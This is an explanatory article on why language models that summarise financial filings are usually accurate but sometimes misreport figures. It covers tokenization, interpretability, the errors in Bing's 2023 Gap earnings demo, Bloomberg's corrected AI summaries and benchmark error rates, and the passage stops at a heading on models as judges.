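# Language models that summarise financial documents: why they are usually accurate and sometimes wrong, and why their word choices are hard to explain

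## How a language model writes a summary of a financial document

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. When a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for a summary, the program writes one that is usually right about revenue, profit and outlook. Sometimes it gets a figure wrong, uses one from the year before, or leaves out a qualification that the company attached to a figure. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this task to illustrate how little anyone understands about the inner workings of such systems. He wrote that nobody can explain precisely why a model summarising a financial document picks some words over others, or "why it occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate".

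Why a model makes mistakes and why it chooses particular words are separate questions. An explanation of the mistakes must also account for the successes, since a model that gets one figure wrong may have copied forty others correctly using the same mechanism. Word choice needs explaining even when the summary is accurate. A model that writes that a profit margin "slipped" rather than "fell" or "narrowed" has made no error, yet something caused the choice and an investor may read something into it. Both questions apply to a wrong number, because a model writes numbers in the same way as it writes words. Amodei's qualifier about precision matters because engineers know the general design of these systems and can record every number a model computes, but cannot explain why those numbers lead to one word rather than another.

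The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, found that "summarization and information extraction" was the top use of generative AI among its members. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its oversight report for 2026, defines this use as condensing large volumes of text and extracting key information from unstructured documents. Only a quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, though that is twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA also noted that firms have started with internal processes and information retrieval, so many of these summaries presumably go to staff and not to clients. This is consistent with another remark in Amodei's essay, that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial settings, where a few mistakes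 could do great harm.

### What the documents contain

US public companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that a 10-K contains audited financial statements, notes that explain the figures in them, a list of risks, and a section in which management gives its own view of the year and compares that year with an earlier period. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K*, the statements cover the past three years in detail, so this year's revenue appears beside two other figures with the same label. A third-quarter 10-Q is often harder to read because it usually has columns for three months and for nine months, each next to the same period a year before. It therefore shows four revenue figures, and someone who asks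 about the quarter wants only the one for the latest three months.

Most of the information needed to interpret a figure in a financial table is elsewhere in the document. The row label gives the item, the column heading gives the period, and a line at the top of the table gives the unit, often millions of dollars. The company may also explain in a note several pages later that it changed how it calculates the figure.

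Investors usually get the news from an earnings release and an earnings call before the filing. Diamond and Yevmenenko (2015) describe the standard format in *Earnings Releases and Earnings Calls*. The release opens with key results, often with a quotation from an executive, followed by financial tables without the full footnotes. The call follows within a few hours. Executives read from a script, then usually take questions, mostly from financial analysts.

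Releases and calls also mix two sorts of figure. Some follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules. Others are adjusted, or "non-GAAP", which means the company has started from the GAAP figure and added or removed certain amounts, such as the cost of closing a factory. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) sets out how its staff police the use of adjusted figures. A company must label an adjusted figure clearly and present the comparable GAAP figure at least as prominently. These rules bind the company, but a summary that drops the word "adjusted" removes the label they require. On a call, as Diamond and Yevmenenko explain, an executive may mention an adjusted figure aloud while the reconciliation to GAAP sits on the company's website, so a model that receives only the transcript may never receive the GAAP figure.

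Tarnbrook Pumps does not exist, but an extract from its earnings release might look like this:

| Year ended December 31 ($ millions) | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,234.5 | 1,150.0 |
| Gross margin | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Operating income | 148.1 | 149.5 |
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Adjusted operating income | 179.0 | 154.7 |

*Adjusted operating income excludes restructuring charges of $30.9 million in 2025 and $5.2 million in 2024. The company expects further restructuring charges in 2026.*

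Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the pumps. Operating margin is the share left after the costs of running the business as well. In 2025 the operating margin was 148.1 divided by 1,234.5, or 12.0%, but a model could plausibly give several wrong answers. It could give 13.0%, which is the figure for the wrong year, or 38.0%, which is the gross margin. It could also divide adjusted operating income by revenue and get 14.5%, which appears nowhere in the table. Operating income fell by about 1% while adjusted operating income rose by about 16%, so a summary could report a fall or a rise depending on which measure it uses.

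### Tokens, and the loop that produces them

Before the model processes this extract, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, and it can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a few digits of a number. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows how several models' tokenizers split 922,436.38. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 receive it as five tokens (922, a comma, 436, a point, 38), and Gemini 2.5 Pro receives it as ten, one for each character. Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, so the paper could report only a token count for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

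By the same pattern, Tarnbrook's revenue of 1,234.5 becomes five tokens in the first scheme (1, a comma, 234, a point, 5) and seven in the second. Either way, the model does not receive the number as a single quantity. It would receive the same token 234 in "234 employees", and only the surrounding tokens show that here it is part of a revenue figure above a billion dollars. *IGC* (2025) found that the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. Written without commas, 1234500 would therefore become 123, 450 and 0, instead of splitting where the commas would go. The value of the leading 123 then depends on how many digits follow it.

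A language model writes a summary one token at a time, in a loop. The model takes the whole sequence, instruction and document together, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then selects one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the selection is. Each run is a forward pass, and a 300-word summary takes roughly 400 of them. The basic loop does not compare finished sentences with the document's tables. Developers can add such a check, and many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but the same loop produces that reasoning.

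A model has to finish the computation for each token in a single pass, and how much computation that takes depends on the size of the token. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch to add three-digit numbers. The best models that handled numbers digit by digit got every test sum right, while the best that handled each number as a single token got about 85% right. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict something from a model's internal activity, on the activity just before the answer began. In the models that wrote their answers digit by digit, the probes could recover the first digit but did little better than chance on the other two, so those models had not yet worked out the rest of the number when they started to write it.

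That result does not apply directly to a commercial model that writes 1,234.5. The small models wrote the units digit first, which allows each digit of a sum to follow from the ones before it, whereas a summary gives the largest digit first. The result also does not show that smaller pieces are always better. Reddy and colleagues tested commercial models on arithmetic in many of the world's numeral scripts and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. However, they varied the input numbers, while Baeumel and colleagues traced the effect they found to the output numbers.

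### Inside one pass

During a pass, the model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This list, which researchers call the residual stream, starts out as little more than a code for the token at that position. The model then works through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Others come from MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into scores for the next token.

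Suppose the model has written the summary of Tarnbrook's release up to the words "Operating margin fell to". For 12 to score highest, attention heads must copy information to the state at "to" from one cell of the table, in the row for operating margin and the column for 2025. The table reached the model as one long string of tokens, without the cell addresses a spreadsheet formula uses, so the model has to recover rows and columns from labels, order and spacing. If the heads copy information from the neighbouring column instead, 13 may score higher than 12, and the sentence will read just as smoothly.

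### The document and stored knowledge

A word in a summary can come from the document or from what the model learned in training, much of which is stored in the MLP layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the second source from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The sentence mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so both had to come from training. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas inside the model, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a concept people can name. When they suppressed these features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used a stored fact about Texas to reach its answer,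 although they also found that it used a more direct shortcut at the same time.

A model needs stored knowledge to summarise a document, both to write English and to recognise that "restructuring charges" are costs. This knowledge becomes a problem when it supplies a fact that should have come from the document. That is very unlikely for Tarnbrook, since no training text mentions the company. But for a large real company, the training data may well include last year's 10-K and much press coverage, and a revenue figure from those sources looks the same in the summary as one copied from the new release.

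An unfaithful statement, often called a hallucination, is one that the source contradicts or does not support. "Operating income rose to $179.0 million" contradicts Tarnbrook's release, in which operating income fell to $148.1 million; the $179.0 million comes from the adjusted row. "Revenue grew on strong demand in Europe" is unsupported, because the extract does not mention regions. A checker can show a contradiction by pointing to a single line, but has to search the entire document to show that a statement has no support, which is slow for a long 10-K.

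A summary's faithfulness to its source is different from its truth. FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, so its definition concerns truth. The sentence about Europe could be true and still be unfaithful to the release. The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a 10-K, and if a company misstates its revenue, a faithful summary will repeat the misstatement.

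### Why no line of code explains a word

In ordinary software, everything the program does follows instructions that someone wrote. Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers add a tip because a programmer put that option there. If the app adds the wrong tip, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code.

A language model also contains code, but that code describes only the general machinery, such as how an attention head multiplies its inputs, and includes nothing about margins or restructuring charges. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which no person set by hand. In training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct tokens would have scored a little higher. Further training then makes the model more likely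 to give answers that people, or other models, rate well. Developers choose the text, the design and the training algorithm, but not the methods the model ends up using to find a figure in a table. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that these learned methods are encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for each word it writes, and that they are inscrutable to the model's developers. An engineer who wanted to know why a summary gave Tarnbrook's operating margin as 13.0% could print a complete and exact record of those computations, but nothing in it would be labelled to show, for example, that the model had read the wrong column.

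## Errors found in summaries that people actually used

In February 2023 Microsoft showed reporters a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on a language model. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft marketing executive, opened the investor relations site of Gap, the clothing retailer, and asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from its latest quarterly earnings release. He then asked for a table comparing Gap's results with those of lululemon, another clothing company. Mehdi called the summary "a massive time savings".

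Many of the figures were wrong, but this drew little attention until the following week. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, then compared Bing's answers with the companies' releases in a post listed in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). He came across the errors while writing a comparison of Microsoft's launch with Google's, according to a CNBC story that ran in the South Western Times as *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*.

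### Bing's figures against the companies' own

The model behind that demonstration is now several generations old, so the case does not show how often current products fail. It is still useful because Bing's figures and the companies' own are both public. The table compares Bing's figures with those that Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022) published for the quarter.

| Item | Bing | Company release |
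|---|---|---|
| Gap gross margin, "adjusted" | 37.4% | 38.7% adjusted, 37.4% reported |
| Gap operating margin, "adjusted" | 5.9% | 3.9% adjusted, 4.6% reported |
| Gap diluted earnings per share, "adjusted" | $0.42 | $0.71 adjusted, $0.77 reported |
| Gap sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |
| Gap operating margin outlook | About 7% | None |
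| Gap earnings per share outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 | None |
| Gap cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| lululemon gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| lululemon operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| lululemon diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing also correctly gave Gap's net sales as $4.04 billion, up 2%, in a sentence that Brereton thought it had copied almost directly from the release. Its cash and inventory figures for lululemon were correct too.

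Bing gave Gap's gross margin as 37.4% and described it as "adjusted for impairment charges related to Yeezy Gap", but 37.4% was the margin before that adjustment. Gap wrote off $53 million related to a line called Yeezy Gap, and without that charge its gross margin was 38.7%. Anyone who searched the release for "37.4" would have found it and might have concluded that the summary was correct.

The 5.9% operating margin and the $0.42 in earnings per share do not appear in the text of Gap's release. Bing also wrongly said that the operating margin excluded "impairment charges and restructuring costs", but Gap did not mention restructuring costs. Gap had excluded the impairment charges and an $83 million gain on the sale of a distribution centre in the UK. The gain was larger than the charges, so Gap's adjusted margin was lower than its reported one.

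Bing also wrote that Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year guidance. CNBC noted that Gap had withdrawn that guidance in August, and the November release contained no forecast for operating margin or earnings per share. None of Bing's three wrong figures for lululemon appears in the company's release or its financial statements.

The people who checked Bing's work made similar mistakes. Bing had written that Gap's merchandise margin fell by 370 basis points, or 3.7 percentage points. Brereton counted this as an error and said the adjusted fall was 480 basis points, but 480 was the reported figure and 370 was the adjusted one. CNBC's story in the South Western Times gave lululemon's adjusted earnings per share as $1.62, and *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gave its adjusted operating margin as 19.4%. Both numbers are in lululemon's release, but they are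 for the same quarter of the previous year. Checkers can make the same kinds of errors as the model, so any count of a model's errors may be wrong.

Microsoft replied that it knew of the findings and expected mistakes during what it called a preview period. Gordon also reported that CNN had found Bing sometimes cited sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. A citation beside a figure therefore did not guarantee that the figure came from the cited page.

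### Bloomberg's article summaries

Bloomberg News began putting AI-generated summaries on its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report by Katie Robertson that Roush (2025) quotes in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. Summarising these articles should be easier than summarising a 10-K, since a news story is short and mostly prose, and someone in the newsroom already knows what it means.

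The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed a summary after publication. Bloomberg corrected one summary that gave the wrong timing for a broad set of tariffs, although the article had correctly reported that President Trump would announce narrower tariffs, on cars, as soon as that day. Bloomberg withdrew one summary because it did not attribute a statement about when tariffs would take effect, and another for an unspecified "inaccuracy". A third wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a steel mill owner's plans.

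Bloomberg responded that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards". Siegler, in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*, quotes the statement and objects that even a 1% failure rate is too high for a feature displayed so prominently.

The 99% is also hard to reconcile with the number of corrections. If Bloomberg published 1,000 summaries a day and 1% fell short, it would have more than three dozen bad summaries within four days, but the three dozen corrections were spread over three months. Bloomberg may have summarised only some of its articles, editors may have caught most of the bad summaries before publication, or many errors may have stayed up without a correction. In its statement, Bloomberg did not give the number of summaries, say who had assessed them, or explain what counted as meeting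 the standard.

Bloomberg also said that its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. But in *Bloomberg and the Bots*, Darcy (2025) reports that some of them said they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. If they are right, the corrections cover the errors people noticed after publication, and the true number was probably higher.

### Errors inside financial firms

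Bing's demonstration and Bloomberg's website were public. Most summaries at brokerage firms are probably internal, and an analyst who finds a wrong figure in one has little reason to announce it. The evidence on such errors is weaker, and some of it comes from companies that sell software to these firms.

Macabacus, which makes Microsoft 365 tools for finance teams, surveyed its own users in 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed", so nearly half were reporting a suspicion. The questions also covered financial models and client presentations, and the results do not show how many of the errors were in summaries of company documents. Macabacus also has a commercial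 interest in the subject, and its marketing chief said that deal teams need "guardrails" to work faster while staying accurate.

The survey suggests that checking is routine but uneven. About 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it went to a client, but 36% of those who used AI daily or weekly worked at firms with no guardrails. Among junior staff, 43% said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior staff.

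The headline on Randall's article is itself an inaccurate summary. The survey asked individuals what they believed, but the headline refers to firms, and it shortens "a client or internal decision-maker" to "clients".

### Sorting the errors by type

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank BNY, sorts errors in financial summaries into ten categories. The researchers needed examples of errors to test detection methods, so they had a language model write 200 passages about fictional companies and events. Most passages contained traps for a particular type of error. For example, a passage meant to provoke entity swaps would name at least three similar organisations and mix their figures together. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to compare each summary with its source and assign any errors to the categories. The table applies these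 categories to the cases above.

| Category | What the summary does | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Attributes a fact to the wrong entity | Possibly the steelworkers' position |
| Numerical error | Gives a wrong number, percentage or date | Most of Bing's margins, and Gap's cash and inventory |
| Negation flip | Reverses or drops a "not" | Possibly the steelworkers' position |
| Temporal confusion | Puts events in the wrong order or at the wrong time | Bloomberg's tariff timing |
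| Causal fabrication | Adds a cause that the source does not give | None |
| Unsupported inference | Draws a conclusion that goes beyond the source | None |
| Detail fabrication | Invents a specific detail | Gap's "restructuring costs" and its earnings forecast |
| Merging claims | Combines separate statements into a false one | Gap's 37.4% "adjusted" gross margin |
| Omission of qualifiers | States a tentative claim as definite | Possibly Bloomberg's missing attribution |
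| Over-generalisation | Widens a claim that had a narrow scope | None |

Some of these assignments are debatable. The steelworkers appear twice because the published description of the correction does not make clear whether the union supported the plans, took no position, or was confused with another group. Bing's sales outlook for Gap does not fit well in any row because its direction, size and period were all wrong. The empty rows may only mean that a wrong number is easier to notice and prove than an invented cause. Similarly, few people would report a dropped caveat as an error, since every statement left in the summary can be true.

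An earlier classification covered only numbers. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had commercial models summarise the management discussion sections of 10-Ks, and the lead author then checked the numbers in a sample of the summaries by hand. Cao and colleagues identified four types of error:

- A fabricated number has no source in the report.
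- An arithmetic error comes from a wrong calculation. One summary gave a company $600 million in unsecured term loans when the report listed loans of $300 million and $250 million.
- A rounding error comes from rounding a figure incorrectly.
- A context mismatch is a real number used for the wrong thing, such as $75 million of profit that the summary presents as $75 million of debt.

Context mismatch describes Bing's 37.4% better than any of the ten newer categories, none of which is specifically for a correct number with the wrong label. But context mismatch can be hard to apply. One of the paper's examples is a summary that put a type of subscription at 89% of revenue in 2018. The report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary's statement appears to be true.

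The older scheme also requires checkers to judge where a number came from. A checker can see that 5.9% is wrong by reading Gap's release, but has to know how the model produced the figure to decide whether it is a fabricated number or an arithmetic error.

### What outsiders could learn about the causes

The 5.9% that Brereton called "completely made up" can be calculated from Gap's release. Gap reported operating income of $186 million, after $53 million of impairment charges and including the $83 million gain. Adding back the charges without removing the gain gives $239 million, which is 5.9% of net sales of $4.04 billion. This would be a half-finished adjustment, consistent with Bing's statement that the figure was adjusted for impairment charges. It does not account for the "restructuring costs", and the match could be a coincidence. Similar arithmetic does not produce the $0.42. Removing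 Gap's disclosed tax benefit leaves about $0.46 of reported earnings per share, or $0.38 of adjusted earnings per share.

Other wrong figures match older documents. In May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings per share of $1.60 to $1.75 for fiscal 2021, the same range that Bing gave for fiscal 2022. Bing's $1.65 for lululemon equals the adjusted earnings per share that lululemon (2021) reported for the second quarter of fiscal 2021. These figures could have come from the model's stored knowledge, or from an old web page that Bing's search software retrieved and added to the model's input.

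Bing's figures only partly match Gap's 2021 forecast, however. In the same release, Gap expected sales growth in the low-to-mid twenties and an operating margin of about 6%, whereas Bing gave growth in the low double digits and a margin of about 7%. Companies also publish so many figures that some will match by chance. Gap Inc. (2018) reported diluted earnings per share of $0.42 for the first quarter of that year, which may be unrelated to Bing's $0.42. Bing's wrong figure for Gap's inventory, $1.9 billion, happens to equal lululemon's revenue for the quarter.

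An outsider could not choose between these explanations without at least the exact text that Bing's software gave the model. Gap publishes its financial tables separately from the text of its release, so the model may not have received them. Missing tables alone would not explain the errors, because the text contains every correct Gap figure in the comparison above. Microsoft said it had analysed Brereton's findings, but it did not give a cause in its public statement.

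Outsiders know even less about Bloomberg's errors. In the tariff case, the article was right about the announcement but the summary was wrong about the wider tariffs, which suggests that summarising introduced the error. When Bloomberg withdrew a summary without specifying the inaccuracy, readers could not tell what type of error it was. The staff complaints that Darcy reported concern why errors reached the website, not why the model made them. The Macabacus survey collected opinions about errors, so it offers no individual case to trace.

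Better records do not necessarily explain the errors. Cao and colleagues had every report, prompt and summary, and could classify each wrong number they found. They still wrote that the underlying causes of their observations were unclear, and noted that all the models they used were closed to outside inspection.

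## How often summaries get figures wrong

To measure an error rate, researchers collect documents, give models a task with known answers and count the failures, rather than waiting for mistakes to become public, as Bing's did. The rate depends on the model and on what the researchers count. They may count single statements, answers to questions or whole summaries, and they may treat a missing dollar sign as an error or ignore it.

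Answers to questions are easier to mark than summaries. A question about Tarnbrook's operating margin in 2025 has one answer, 12.0%, and a short program can check the model's answer against it. Two good summaries of the same release may have few sentences in common, so someone has to check every statement against the source. Most published error rates for financial documents therefore come from question-answering tests, which measure how well a model finds and calculates figures, not how well it summarises.

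### Hidden figures in annual reports

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models without writing any questions. They hid one figure in a sentence from the part of a 10-K where management discusses the year, then asked the model to restore it from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. The correct answer was the figure the company had written. For Tarnbrook, a model might see "Revenue rose to [blank] in 2025" and have to supply $1,234.5 million.

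A program marked the answers. It compared the model's number with the correct one after rounding both to the precision of the less precise number, so "$1.2 billion" would also pass for Tarnbrook's revenue. The unit had to be right too, so a model that wrote "$150" for "$150 million" failed.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the hidden figures into four levels. Tarnbrook's revenue is a direct lookup because it is in one cell. Its revenue growth of 7.3% is a comparative calculation because it uses one measure from two periods. Operating margin would be a bivariate calculation from operating income and revenue if the table did not already give it. The rise of about one percentage point in adjusted operating margin would be a multivariate calculation because it takes two divisions and a subtraction.

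In a pilot, financial experts chose and classified 300 figures from nine companies' reports. The scores, published in November 2025, are for models that were then among the best.

| Level | Figures in pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 212 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Comparative calculation | 58 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| Bivariate calculation | 22 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
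| Multivariate calculation | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 300 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 89.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 failed on five of the eight multivariate figures, but those failures lowered its overall score by less than two points. If the four levels had been equally common, it would have scored 77% instead of 93%. The pilot's mix is realistic because it reflects the figures that companies put in their own prose and that a reader can derive from the tables. The overall score may therefore be a fair guide to an ordinary summary, which mostly repeats figures from single cells, but a poor one to any figure the model had to work out. The multivariate score also rests on very few items, so each one moves it by 12.5 points.

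The main test was larger, with 2,406 figures from 453 companies in the S&P 500 index. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Here accuracy did not fall steadily with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% on lookups, 94.0% on comparisons, 96.3% on bivariate calculations and 90.0% on multivariate ones. There were only ten multivariate figures, and the difficulty levels came from a vote among the models that answered correctly. At least one of Claude Sonnet 4's published scores is also wrong, because its results for the four levels, including 82.6% on comparisons, can average no more than about 93%, below its overall 95.6%.

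Restoring a hidden figure can be harder than summarising, because a model summarising the original report can see the figure. One hidden figure was the $20.2 million that a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture, which had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the table to work out that the centre carried about $39.7 million of debt, subtracted that from the price, and took 90% of the rest, which gives about $20.2 million. The test is easier in another respect, because the surrounding sentence shows which figure belongs in the gap, while a model writing a summary has to select the right figure itself.

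Smaller and open models did much worse. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, restored only 37.0% of the figures in the main test. In many of its failures, it gave the right digits but left out "million". Zhang and colleagues calculated that correcting these scale errors alone would have raised its score to 57.7%.

### Similar documents side by side

The same Llama model scored 95.0% in a test by Seekr, an AI company. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Ben Faircloth of Seekr asked two open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, first giving them only the statement that contained the answer. A model given one statement has far fewer wrong numbers to choose from than one given the 19 tables of an average FAITH report, which probably explains part of the gap between 95% and 37%.

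Seekr then added similar statements from other years alongside the correct one. In a third version, software had to search the whole collection for the right statement before the model answered.

| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

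The scores in the last row cover only the questions that the models answered. Most of the fall in that row happened because the search often returned the wrong statement. The search cannot explain the fall in the middle row, because the right statement was always present. Llama gave eight more wrong answers in that row, and Qwen gave four more. Qwen's four could be chance, but both models got worse, and Seekr used a method that tracks which source shaped each answer to confirm that models sometimes relied on the wrong year's statement.

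*GT-FENG* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, in which 11 models answered questions about amounts in articles whose wording had changed over time. When the models worked from retrieved text, 72.8% of their wrong answers were amounts that appeared in a retrieved version. In 59.9% of cases, the amount came from the version now in force and was absent from the version that applied to the question. Most of these errors were therefore real figures from the wrong version, like revenue taken from last year's 10-K.

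*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tests models for this kind of confusion using 7,500 questions about the filings of 43 companies. A third of the questions concern one passage of one filing, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. In the main test, each model received the passages it needed, so a poor search could not cause an error.

| | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
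|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Fin-R1, a model trained for finance | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

The average fell by 18.6 points when questions compared companies and by 14.35 points when they followed one company through time. The paper's abstract attaches these two numbers to the wrong tasks.

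These scores look far worse than FAITH's partly because the marking was stricter. To count as correct, an answer had to be complete as well as accurate. On questions about one passage, 41% of GPT-5's answers were accurate but incomplete, and 15% contained a factual error. The factual error rate rose to 24% for questions about several years and 29% for questions about several companies. Even if incomplete answers are set aside, GPT-5 did much worse than the experts, who made factual errors in fewer than 3% of their answers on every task.

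In one error that Jiang and colleagues describe, the model swapped two years' percentages when tracking a company's revenue by region. The filing gave 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but the model reversed them and so reported a rise instead of a fall. A check that both numbers appear in the filing would have missed this error.

When models had to work from the five passages a search returned, no combination of model and search method answered more than about 26% of questions correctly on any task. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of this loss in accuracy to the search. For questions about several companies, the search often found nothing about at least one of them.

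### Scores for newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are now several generations old, and newer models do better on many tasks. Scores from autumn 2026 cover related work but not the same tests.

*Recognition Is Not Grounding* (October 2026) covers financial documents in English, French and Greek. One task was to sort the numbers in a text into seven classes. On a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.4 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.9. These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, the kind companies are likely to use to summarise documents in bulk.

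A second task measured identifying a financial concept separately from finding every number that belongs to it. When Gemini identified the concept correctly, it found only 81.7% of the matching numbers in English and 75.1% in Greek. So a model can recognise that a passage is about restructuring charges and still miss one of the charges.

Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* scores the strongest models on an index that combines tests of finance, software and other paid work. On October 6, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. The index includes long tasks with many steps, so a score of 69% does not mean that 31% of the figures in a summary would be wrong.

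Other organisations test how faithfully models summarise text in general. Vectara, which runs a leaderboard of hallucination rates, has models summarise articles from a private collection. This makes it less likely that a model has trained on the articles.

Petrova (November 2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in the summaries above Google's search results had no support in the cited sources. This measures faithfulness to the sources, and an unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of false claims may be lower. Search summaries also draw on several web pages, whereas a summary of an earnings release has a single source.

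### From single statements to whole summaries

If each of the n statements in a summary is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole summary is correct is pⁿ. For example, a summary of 20 statements that are each 99% likely to be correct has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of containing no errors.

| Each statement is right | 5 statements, no error | 20 statements, no error | 50 statements, no error |
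|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 99% of the time | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 95% of the time | 77.4% | 35.8% | 7.7% |

A model that gets 99% of statements right can still make an error in almost one in five summaries of 20 statements. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% reduces that to one in fifty, but an analyst who reads ten such summaries a day would still encounter an error about once a week.

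In practice, errors tend to occur together. If a model mistakes Tarnbrook's 2024 column for the current year, it will report three wrong figures: revenue of $1,150.0 million, operating income of $149.5 million and an operating margin of 13.0%. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the model reads its own output as it writes. Once it has given the wrong revenue, it may calculate growth from that number. A filing with restated figures and several adjusted measures will also lead to more errors than a simple one.

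This clustering makes a summary more likely to be free of errors, even when the error rate per statement stays the same. In 100 summaries of 20 statements each, a 1% error rate means about 20 wrong statements. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 18 different summaries. If they come in groups of ten, they fall in two, and the other 98 summaries have no errors. The 82% figure is therefore too low when errors cluster, but the summaries with errors have more of them.

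Errors also repeat when a model tries the same task again. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned US government accounts, one task was to find a balance in a 1945 table in which a digit had faded. AI agents found the correct figure, $6,679,298,407.45, in 11 of 30 attempts. In 16 attempts they read the faint 8 as a 6 and gave $6,679,296,407.45. They could have worked out the digit from other totals on the same page. Taking the most common answer would have given the wrong figure, although agreement among independent attempts is normally good evidence.

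The same model can look excellent or poor depending on whether one counts wrong statements, summaries with errors, or published corrections. If a publisher's model writes 1,000 summaries of 20 statements each, and 1% of statements are wrong, with errors independent, then about 200 statements are wrong and about 182 summaries contain at least one error. If editors fix four-fifths of those summaries before publication and readers notice a quarter of the rest, the publisher issues about nine corrections. The error rate is then 1% per statement and 18% per summary, and the correction rate is 0.9% of summaries.

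To convert one of these rates into another, we would need to know the length of the summaries, how errors cluster, and how many errors editors and readers catch. Bloomberg's 99% is the share of summaries that met an unstated standard, so a 1% error rate per statement in a laboratory test neither confirms nor contradicts it. If a "good" summary meant one with 20 statements, all correct, a model could get only about one statement in 2,000 wrong and still reach 99%.

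### Models as judges

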